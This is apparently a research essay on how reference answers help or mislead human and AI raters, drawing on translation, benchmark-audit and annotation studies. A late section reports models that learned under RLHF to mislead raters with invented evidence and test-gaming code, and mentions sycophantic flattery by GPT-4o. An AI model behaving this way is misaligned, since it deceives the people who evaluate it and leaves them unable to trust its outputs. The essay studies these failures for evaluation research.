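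The prompt that reached 79.1% also told judges to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This is a reasonable defence against padding, but in the bridge example it would lead judges to penalise an answer for mentioning slower ambulances, rather than just give it no credit for the point.

Some graders can credit an answer that takes a different approach from the reference. In *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), AI judges compare long German legal opinions with model solutions that average 7,080 words. They are to credit a departure from the solution only if it is legally sound. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowledge of the law, and a reference is supposed to help raters who lack that knowledge. A lay rater following the same rule would often have to guess.

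The researchers tested the scoring by submitting each model solution as an answer, which scored 100, and the solution to a different case, which scored 0. A second expert's independently written solution to the same case would have been a more revealing test, because its score would have shown how many points a sound answer loses for taking a different approach. The same test would directly measure false rejections by human raters.

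Human examiners don't offer a firm standard either. Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which many examiners marked the same law exam answers, and the harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. They also describe a method that takes criteria from the reference and separately scores how much of the required content an answer covers and how much of what it says is right. Its scores correlated with expert judgment at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a single overall score. The second score addresses the weakness that let an invented claim about ambulances go unpenalized, but someone or something still has to check claims that the reference doesn't cover.

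For advice, avoiding harmful statements can matter more than how much of the reference an answer covers. *PReMind* (2026), a test of advice about hazards, uses references that list acceptable alternatives along with the expected answer. The rater can therefore accept advice the reference's author wouldn't have given first, provided the author listed it. A valid action counts wherever it appears in the response, but an instruction that would be dangerous for the particular user outweighs any good advice around it. Leaving out a personal detail doesn't by itself make an answer harmful.

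## What happens when the reference is wrong or worse than the answer?

One good translation in Ma and colleagues' experiment got a low score because its reference contained a mistake. References can have other faults, and each kind causes raters to make different errors. Suppose a library is open 9 to 5 on weekdays and 10 to 1 on Saturdays, and someone asks a model for the opening hours.

| Fault | Reference answer | Effect on ratings |
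|---|---|---|
| False | "Weekdays 8 to 5, Saturdays 10 to 1" | Raters reject correct answers and approve answers that repeat the mistake |
| Incomplete | "Weekdays 9 to 5" | Raters may reject answers that mention Saturdays and approve answers that omit them |
| Outdated | Last year's hours | Raters reject current answers and approve old ones |
| Correct but poor | The right hours, buried in a long paragraph about the building | Raters may score a clearer answer too low |

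Raters can still reach the right verdict when the reference is false. If the reference gives the wrong opening time for a library and the model gives a different wrong time, raters will reject the answer, though for the wrong reason. An outdated reference causes the same two errors as a false one, leading raters to reject correct answers and approve wrong ones that match it. These false approvals may be more common with an outdated reference, because a model trained on old text can easily give the same outdated answer.

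In practice, rejecting correct answers seems to be a larger problem than accepting wrong ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* used answers to factual questions that had been labelled correct or incorrect by whether they agreed with a list of references. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of these answers without seeing the references. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually right, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. Some of the references were incomplete and others out of date, so these figures combine several kinds of fault.

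### Why more raters do not help

Careless raters make different mistakes, which a majority vote can correct. A faulty reference pushes every rater towards the same mistake.

In this invented example, raters judge a set of correct answers. Without references, each rater marks 80% of them correct, and the raters make mistakes independently. With references, each rater follows the reference 95% of the time, but one reference in ten is wrong.

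| | No reference | One reference in ten false |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 80% | 86% |
| How often two raters agree | 68% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy of a majority of 5 | 94% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a majority of 25 | over 99.9% | 90% |

In this example, references help a single rater and raise agreement, but they make the panel less accurate. The panel's accuracy can't exceed 90%, however many raters join. The example overstates how accurate a panel is without references, because raters' mistakes are rarely independent and a fluent falsehood can fool most of them. References can therefore still be worth having, but their error rate limits how accurate a panel can be.

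The usual checks on raters don't detect this either. Many projects test raters on questions with known answers, and if one of those answers is wrong, a rater who notices will look careless.

Errors that all go in one direction can also change a decision. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* compared ways of estimating how likely a model's answer is to be right. A program that labelled answers by exact match with the references marked 42% of the correct answers wrong and passed no wrong ones. The estimates that looked better by those labels were worse by human labels. Using them to give only answers with an estimate of at least 0.8 would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat on new questions found a much smaller difference, which could have been due to chance.

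### How often expert answer keys are faulty

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version in June 2026. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. The errors include both faulty problem statements and wrong answers, and Epoch doesn't give separate counts. A month earlier, Epoch had announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review was flagging fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

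A faulty answer key can hide a better model's lead, because models that can't solve the problem lose no points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier example, a fault in the grading of one problem that was discovered in January 2026. Regrading showed that the models that had solved it were four versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Pro, all among OpenAI's strongest at the time.

The other large audit concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Its answer key is a set of tests, small programs that check whether a model's code works. These tests are only an analogy to a reference shown to a person because, unlike a person, a test can't allow for a good solution that its author didn't foresee.

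OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. Three experts had independently vetted each problem in 2024, so even careful review had missed many faults.

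In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so many valid solutions failed. A human rater with a reference solution would probably accept a different function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. One problem's description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three. This fault could also mislead a human rater, who may assume that everything in the reference is necessary.

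OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate applies to those problems, not the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. As models improve, they solve most of the sound problems, so faulty ones make up a larger share of the remaining failures. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests check too little and wrongly approve incomplete solutions. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

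These rates come from unusually difficult material and shouldn't be applied to every answer key. But answer keys for short factual questions can contain errors too. Ho and colleagues discarded 39 of 200 such questions because the gold answer was incorrect.

### When the model's answer is better

A reference can be factually correct and still be a poor standard. In translation, researchers can measure this because some WMT campaigns have annotators check the human reference for errors along with the other translations.

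In results Kim and colleagues compiled for *REBEAL*, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the two English–German references ranked sixth and ninth of 19, the English–Spanish reference eighth of 15, and the Japanese–Chinese reference second of 15. Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments (usually a sentence or a short passage), depending on the language pair.

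Many of these errors are minor matters of style, and a reference that ranks eighth overall can still be the best translation of a particular sentence. But it is no longer safe to assume that the reference is better than the answer. When raters must judge how fully a translation expresses the reference's meaning, they can give a translation that is better than the reference full marks at most, and they may deduct points where it avoids the reference's mistakes.

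The main experiment in *REBEAL* tested scoring software. Kim and colleagues deliberately damaged references and checked whether the scores changed. Swapped names were the hardest fault to detect, yet swapping names in the reference raised the score on chrF, which measures overlapping characters, by an average of 43 points. This is puzzling because a swapped name should make the reference less like a correct translation, so I would treat this part of the study with caution.

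They also looked for naturally occurring flaws in references, using 288 English–German segments in which a second human translation had no marked errors. These second translations scored lower where the reference was flawed. However, scores from a program that doesn't use the reference fell by about as much, so those segments may have been harder to translate.

In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) had people rate reference translations against the source text. The official WMT 2019 reference averaged 85.3 out of 100 over 1,997 sentences, and a second professional translation averaged 86.7. Taking the higher-rated of the two for each sentence raised the average to 92.8. Adding two paraphrased versions and taking the highest-rated of the four raised it to 95.3.

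Part of this gain must be due to chance, because each score was an average of only three ratings, and choosing the highest score also selects for ratings that happened to be high. If the references were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of about 12 points, choosing the higher of two would raise the average by about 7, roughly the gain Freitag and colleagues found. The references probably did differ in quality, but these figures don't show by how much.

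Better-rated references weren't always more useful, either. A paraphrase of the official reference was rated only 81.8, but automatic scores based on it agreed with human rankings of translation systems at least as well as scores based on the best-of-four set. The paraphrase followed the source's word order less closely, so it didn't favour translations that copied that order. This result is for automatic scoring, and human raters may depend less on word order.

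### Do AI judges follow a false reference?

For *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee and colleagues replaced correct references with false ones that contradicted what the judges knew. Each false reference was either a random answer of the same type or a plausible mistake. In one, the actor Bing Russell replaced Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Thirteen judges then graded two answers to each question, one correct and one repeating the false reference.

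The table shows how often four judges accepted each answer to questions from SciQ, a set of science questions, when the reference was false.

| Judge | Random swap: accepted the falsehood | Random swap: accepted the truth | Plausible swap: accepted the falsehood | Plausible swap: accepted the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 18.8% | 76.2% | 11.7% |
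| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 99.8% | 3.6% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to judges relying on their own knowledge, but the judges behaved differently. Qwen often accepted the true answer even when the reference contradicted it. With random swaps, GPT-4o usually rejected both answers, as if an answer had to match both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge. GPT-5, the newest model tested, almost always followed the reference, even when the reference was absurd.

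The study counts GPT-5's behaviour as a success because the judges' task was to grade against the reference. That makes sense when the reference is newer than the judge's knowledge. But if the reference is false, a judge that follows it will approve nearly every answer that repeats the mistake. Qwen's behaviour would then be closer to what a developer wants.

Other results support the idea that the judges' own knowledge causes the conflict. When the replacement matched a judge's own answer, the judge graded almost as accurately as with the original reference. Judges also followed the replacement more often when the question was about a fast-changing fact, presumably because they were less confident about it. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its errors but didn't eliminate them.

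### Would people defer more?

On specialist questions, laypeople would probably defer to the reference more than GPT-4o did, since they rarely have a view of their own. They would probably object to "Bing Russell" as a reference answer but not to a wrong drug dose that looked plausible. No published experiment seems to have given raters of AI answers a key with planted errors. The closest evidence covered so far is from Jain and colleagues' study, in which crowdworkers did worse when an AI fact-checker gave them a wrong verdict than when they had no help.

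Evidence also comes from people correcting a machine's work. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied five students with months of training in marking the grammar of sentences. For each of 360 sentences, one student marked the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two others reviewed the output of two grammar programs, Turbo and RBG. Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced what they saw, and they had to explicitly approve or correct every label.

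If the starting point had no influence, each program should agree about equally well with all three final versions. The table shows the share of words on which each program agreed with each version.

| The reviewer started from | Agreement with Turbo | Agreement with RBG |
|---|---|---|
| A person's work | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The reviewers left many labels in place that people starting from scratch would not have chosen. Some of these may have been acceptable alternatives, so the fifth student judged the disagreements without knowing where each label came from. The student preferred the label chosen from scratch 74–85% of the time when only one of the two programs had produced the label the reviewer approved, but only 52–58% of the time when both had. So the reviewers had let real mistakes through, mainly where only one program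 had made the error.

Other studies found little or no harm. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) report in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* that starting from the output of a highly accurate program made grammar annotation faster and more consistent without lowering its quality. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), annotators who saw suggestions agreed with unaided annotators about as well as unaided annotators agreed with each other. One possible reason is that accurate suggestions pass on fewer mistakes. Annotators may also follow suggestions less when they can check them against the text.

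Unlike the students, raters who depend on a reference answer usually can't check it and are told to treat it as correct. Both differences suggest they would defer to it more.

### Letting raters dispute the reference

Raters need a way to report a suspected fault without having to choose between following the reference and overruling it. They could mark the reference as disputed and give a reason, ideally with evidence. The developer would then keep the affected ratings out of the results until an expert had ruled on the dispute. If the expert agreed that the reference was at fault, raters would re-judge every answer they had compared with it.

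OpenAI used a similar procedure to audit SWE-Bench Pro. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, forming their own opinions before they saw the automated analysis. They rated the severity of each fault and sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. Because these engineers were looking for faults, they had more reason to stop and object than an ordinary rater who is paid per answer.

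The share of ratings that lead to a dispute can also help measure the quality of the references, but it isn't itself the error rate. If q is the share of faulty references, s the chance that a rater disputes a faulty one and f the chance that they dispute a sound one, then

dispute rate = qs + (1 − q)f

Suppose 10% of references are faulty, and raters dispute 20% of the faulty ones and 2% of the sound ones. Raters then dispute 3.8% of all references, well below the 10% that are faulty. A developer can estimate the dispute rates for faulty and sound references by planting some with known faults among others that experts have verified, and then use those rates to calculate the share of faulty references from the overall dispute rate.

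Having more raters helps to find faulty references. If ten of 100 references are faulty and ten people use each reference, about nine of the faulty ones will draw at least one dispute, as will about 16 of the 90 sound ones. An expert who checks those 25 references will find most of the faults. This assumes that raters notice faults independently, which is too optimistic for a plausible mistake that nearly everyone misses.

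A developer shouldn't count an unresolved dispute as a wrong answer. When AI judges in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* replied that they couldn't judge an answer, 79–89% of those answers were correct.

Software can find some faults in references that raters miss, but probably not the most plausible ones. Kim and colleagues tried to detect damaged references by comparing scores with and without the reference. This worked fairly well for text left untranslated or taken from a neighbouring passage, but one of the best scoring programs did no better than chance at detecting swapped names.

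Disputes also don't reveal mistakes that appear in both the reference and the model's answer, because the two match and the rater has no reason to object. To find these mistakes, an expert has to check a random sample of the answers that raters approved.

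## Which ways of showing a reference reduce these errors?

Much of the evidence on how to show a reference comes from studies of people checking an AI's suggestion, which is usually less reliable than an expert's answer. It's still relevant because in both cases a person has to decide how far to follow an answer they were given.

Marking errors first can change how raters score a text. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and then gave each text an overall score, while another group only gave scores. The first group's scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely, although the averages were about the same (3.59 out of 5, compared with 3.65). Part of this effect may be an artefact, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so a rater who imagined an error would also have lowered the score. Marking errors also cost more,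 at £0.60 per pair of texts compared with £0.30.

A reference might similarly direct raters to the facts before a confident tone sways them. But it could also stop them from thinking for themselves.

### Judging before or after seeing the reference

Raters can see the reference from the start, or they can record a verdict first and revise it after seeing the reference. Judging first should help mainly when the reference is wrong, because raters will already have their own verdict to compare with it.

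*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared judging before and after seeing an AI's assessment. In the first experiment, 150 people judged three criminal cases from witness statements, and a supposed AI system gave the wrong assessment of the last case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But most of this advantage disappeared when the first group saw the assessment and could revise their answers. Then 43.2% were right, not significantly more than the 34.2% of the other group who were right with the assessment in view. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right with the AI's assessment in view.

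The wrong advice mostly made people unsure. Of the 150 people in the first experiment, only 25 adopted it, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on checking AI judges, overstates this result when it cites the study as evidence that seeing the AI's assessment first usually leads to blind agreement.

Developers should therefore keep both verdicts, since the first may be better. When a rater changes their mind, developers can send the case to an expert.

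Judging first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs with help from an AI tool. Those who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who diagnosed first missed some useful corrections. Those who saw the output from the start did only slightly better overall, because they also followed the AI's mistakes. Judging first took no longer, though it may for raters who have to reread a long answer.

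Whether judging first pays off depends on how many references are wrong. Suppose it raises accuracy by g points when the reference is wrong and lowers it by l points when the reference is right. It then helps overall only if the share of wrong references is above

l / (g + l)

If g is 15 and l is 3, the threshold is 17%. A developer whose references are 95% correct would do better to show them from the start.

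If raters judge first, the reference should appear without an argument against their verdict. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people chose first and then saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They relied too heavily on the AI about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation, so the argument may have cancelled the benefit of choosing first. Developers could copy the procedure in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), in which people record their answer and confidence, see the advice, pick out the features it highlighted to show that they read it, and then answer again.

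Whatever the order, the interface shouldn't preselect a verdict. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to label themes in conversations about Covid-19 and vaccines. A majority of unaided annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. When annotators could see the suggestions, this rose to 81–87%. All five annotators chose 8% of the suggested labels without help, and 38% when the interface pre-highlighted them. The suggestions saved no time. The task had no single right answer, so these figures show influence rather than error. But the student annotators in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many wrong suggestions.

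### One reference or several?

Showing raters several differently worded references should reduce false rejections, because raters can see that a correct answer can take more than one form. The closest evidence comes from three experiments on second opinions in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024). Always showing a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation made people follow wrong recommendations less often, but also made them reject more correct ones. Letting people decide when to ask for a human second opinion avoided this trade-off in some cases.

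The comparison with second opinions is imperfect, because a second opinion may contradict the first, while several references should agree. But it suggests showing one reference and letting raters open another when they are unsure. If raters open the second reference only before rejecting an answer, it may lead them to approve the answer instead, but it won't help them catch errors in answers they already plan to approve. The developer should therefore also encourage them to open it before approving.

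How the developer obtains the extra references also matters. Paraphrases of one checked answer are easy to produce, but they repeat any mistake in it and show only one choice of what to include. Disagreements between answers by different experts can reveal a mistake. However, if each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and their mistakes are independent, about 14% of questions with three references will have at least one wrong reference. A rater who approves any answer that matches any reference could approve more wrong answers than with a single reference. Three references also take about three times as long to read as one.

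### Prose, a bare answer or a list of points

Suppose the question is why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The reference could take three forms:

- **Prose:** "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower."
- **Bare answer:** "Lower air pressure."
- **List:** The answer must attribute the effect to lower air pressure. Accept "less atmosphere above the water". Do not accept "colder air".

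The bare answer is quickest to read and gives raters little wording to match, but it doesn't help them judge an explanation. Prose does help with that, though raters may treat every detail in it as necessary. The list should reduce both kinds of error, because it separates what an answer must contain from how it might be worded. But it takes the most work to write, since the expert has to anticipate other good answers.

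A study of AI judges suggests that adding detailed criteria to an official answer may help little. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six low-cost AI judges grade answers to 12 Taiwanese exam questions. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of score variation that comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between judges. It was 0.880 with the official answer and detailed criteria, 0.888 with the official answer alone, and 0.628 with neither, when scores also rose by 7% of full marks. But reliable judges can still be wrong, and only five of the questions separated the answers clearly.

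In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025), a seven-item rubric did make an AI grader significantly more accurate on two mathematical proof questions. The grader was an older model, which may have been less able to identify what mattered without a rubric.

In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two reviewers marked 171 quiz answers with the same rubric and gave identical scores on only about 45% of them. Splitting the reference into single facts, as Liu and colleagues did for summaries, may improve agreement between raters.

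*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends that experts decide which information matters and leave the matching to AI. The essay also cites research showing that people refine their criteria as they grade. A developer should therefore expect to add acceptable alternatives to the list as raters find them, then have raters re-judge earlier answers that the old list unfairly excluded.

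### Showing the source as well

Showing the source beside the reference gives raters a chance to notice when the reference is wrong, though how well this works depends on the mistake.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, with the table shown on the same screen. They caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules about which emissions to count, although every screen listed the rules. Everyone could see the table, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. But it suggests that a source helps least with errors that take knowledge of the subject to catch, which are also the ones non-expert raters most need help with.

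Reading the source takes time, so for a long document it makes sense to show only the relevant passage and link to the rest. The instructions should also tell raters to follow the source if it conflicts with the reference. Otherwise they may use the reference as a checklist and reject true statements that aren't in it, as Gemini did with the news summaries.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Requiring evidence from raters who dispute a reference would probably discourage both justified and mistaken disputes. A developer trying to find faulty references should make it easy to flag one and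 leave the evidence optional.

### Instructions and practice items

Telling raters to judge meaning instead of wording may not be enough, because they may not recognise the same meaning in another form. In the college mathematics study, one student answered (5/9)e⁶ + 1/9, and the expected answer was 1/9(5e⁶ + 1). A rater who is rusty at algebra might not see that the two are equal. A practice item could show both and explain why they match. Raters also need practice with wrong answers that closely resemble the reference, or they may learn to be lenient.

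In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), human essay graders trained on two sample essays with suggested scores and reasons for them. A developer could use the same format for practice items, though the study doesn't test whether this training improved grading.

Even without feedback, the first few items can affect later ratings. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024) had people rate how positive or negative 15 food reviews were, from 1 to 5. The researchers treated each review's average score from a large group as the right answer. Starting with very positive reviews lowered people's later scores, and starting with very negative ones raised them.

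The researchers then added three reviews at the start to reduce this anchoring. The first was not extreme, the second was very negative, and the third was near the middle of the scale. Excluding the error that is unavoidable when people can give only whole numbers, the average error was 0.47 points with these three reviews, 0.54 with three random ones and 0.58 with none. The same selection rules reduced the error from 0.21 to 0.16 on hotel reviews.

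These results should be treated with some caution because the researchers kept adding participants until they reached statistical significance, which makes chance findings more likely. The task also involved no references. Beck and colleagues found no lasting effect when the first three AI figures were all correct or all wrong. The results may differ because Beck and colleagues' participants could check each figure against a table, while Toker and colleagues' participants had to decide for themselves what a 3 or a 4 meant. If so, the choice of first items matters more for quality scores than for correct-or-incorrect verdicts when raters can see a reference.

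Three practice items add 20% to a batch of 15 but only 1% to a batch of 300, so they add little work for raters who stay on a project.

### A test for a team's own raters

A team can measure how much a reference helps its own raters, and how much bias it introduces, by varying three things: whether the answer is correct, whether its wording is close to the reference, and whether the rater sees the reference. For the boiling-water question, with the prose reference above, the four answers might be:

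| | Close to the reference | Far from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because air pressure is lower there." | "Up there, less atmosphere pushes down on the pan, so bubbles of vapour form sooner." |
| Wrong | "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air temperature is lower." | "The cold surroundings draw heat out of the pan, which starts the bubbling early." |

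Both wrong answers make the same mistake, so if raters accept one more often than the other, it shouldn't be because its mistake is harder to spot. An expert should confirm that all four answers are as intended.

The team writes four such answers for each of 40 questions and randomly assigns 40 raters to each condition. Every rater judges one answer per question, ten of each type, which gives 400 verdicts per type in each condition. Using different raters in each condition prevents one condition from affecting a rater's verdicts in another. In one of the two fields covered by *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, annotators continued to favour the machine's labels after the suggestions had stopped.

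Here are some invented results, including a third group that did practice items before rating with the reference.

| Answers accepted | No reference | Reference | Reference and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, close wording | 72% | 96% | 95% |
| Correct, far wording | 70% | 78% | 88% |
| Wrong, close wording | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Wrong, far wording | 56% | 8% | 8% |

Raters distinguish correct answers from wrong ones better when they see the reference. Without it, they accept 71% of correct answers and reject 43% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.57. With it, they accept 87% and reject 85%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.86.

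The two biases are differences between differences:

dissimilarity bias = (correct close − correct far) with reference − (correct close − correct far) without

similarity bias = (wrong close − wrong far) with reference − (wrong close − wrong far) without

Dissimilarity bias is (96 − 78) − (72 − 70) = 16 points, and similarity bias is (22 − 8) − (58 − 56) = 12 points. Both calculations subtract the gap without a reference because some wordings may be clearer or more persuasive than others.

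In this example, raters accept 78% of the differently worded correct answers with the reference and 70% without it. The reference raises acceptance of closely worded correct answers much more. Practice reduces dissimilarity bias to 5 points but leaves similarity bias at 10, so the team should next look for ways to help raters notice small but important differences from the reference.

With 400 verdicts per percentage, the margin of error on the 16-point bias is about ±8 points. With 100 it would be about ±15, too wide to be much use. Both margins are calculated as if the verdicts were independent. But some raters are harsher than others and some questions are harder, so the team should calculate the margins by resampling whole raters and whole questions.

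All the references in this test are correct, so it can't show whether judging first protects raters from wrong ones. To test that, the team can add questions with deliberately false references and a group of raters who judge before seeing the reference. The team can compare this group's final verdicts with those of raters who saw the reference from the start, which gives g on the false references and l on the correct ones. It can then use g and l to check whether its real references are wrong often enough for judging first to be worthwhile.

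## What does a model learn from ratings made with references?

There seems to be no published experiment that compares a model trained on ratings made with references to one trained on ratings made without them. The best-known study of what a model can learn from raters' weaknesses used raters who had no reference.

### Learning to convince

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave small language models two tasks. In the reading task, the model gets a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), picks one of two answers and argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the tests for that problem (34 on average).

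For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two models' responses. The task-specific one had learned to predict people's verdicts on arguments about these passages. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. The researchers had noticed that people usually test a program on two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests.

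People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers had three minutes per question with the passage on screen. For programming, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test inputs. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which model they were judging.

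| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Rater error before → after | False approvals before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The correctness of the model's answers barely changed. The false-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than chance. Their error rate rose much more than approval did, so they must have rejected more correct answers as well as approving more wrong ones.

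The raters worked as hard after the models were trained as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the trained models' programs. But 5,000 tokens take about a quarter of an hour to read, so they could only skim for support. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs became harder to read while passing the few tests that raters wrote. One rater was completely confident in a program that had passed four of the rater's own tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

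### A flaw in the training

The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder with 7 billion parameters each, are now long out of date, but the training setup is a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how plausible it sounded.

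The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages in the training set, and it judged that 88.6% lacked the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a model can't learn to find the right answer, but it can learn to argue well for a guess.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to shortening the model's passages and withholding them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the newer model or the new prompts must have made some difference too.

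They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups. In programming, the training code cut off about 35% of the prompts, but they would be somewhat surprised if this and a limit on program length explained most of the effect.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters with limited time can't check a long article either. They defend the shortened passages as common practice when computing power is limited. The first point is reasonable, but the second is less persuasive because no developer would want to train a model mainly on questions it can't answer.

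The rerun suggests that training can produce correct answers once the necessary information is available. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better-informed reward, because the model being trained also got the full passage. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk that optimising for human approval encourages models to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Lambert describes a related case of flattery after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the updated model called this "incredibly powerful".

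Zhou isolates the effect of the reward better, but uses an AI judge. A small model answered primary-school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers without a reference and trained on those judgments. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct one, the judge's approval no longer outpaced accuracy, which rose by about three points.

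How far approval exceeds accuracy depends on both kinds of rating error:

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false approvals − accuracy × false rejections

A reference reduces the first term by lowering the rate of false approvals. The gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, so it has less room to grow when a model is usually right. In Zhou's experiments, the gap after training was only about 9 points when a model wrote out its reasoning and got 84% of answers right.

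Zhou also reduced false approvals without a reference. The judge approved 72% of wrong answers when prompted to recompute the solution, but only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the answer it was judging. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, and raters who need a reference often can't.

### Rewarding only the right answer

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report training on correctness itself, rewarding the reading model for choosing the right answer and the programming model for passing every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. More of the outputs were correct, but approval rose only slightly or fell. False approvals rose much less than after the original training.

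On the reading task, raters often found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counted as not approving. The reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training didn't favour good arguments. The shortened passages may also have contributed, if this training used them too, because a model can't cite evidence it hasn't seen. Low approval isn't entirely bad here, since a rater who is unsure about a weak argument hasn't been misled. In programming, where the tests ran the whole output, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

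Similarly, a model might not learn to explain its answers well if the reference shown to raters gives only the final answer. If the reference for the boiling-water question is just "lower air pressure", a rater who checks only for that phrase will give a clear explanation and a muddled one the same score. Developers who want good explanations need a reference that includes the reasoning, or a separate score for the explanation.

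### Training with a judge that has the reference

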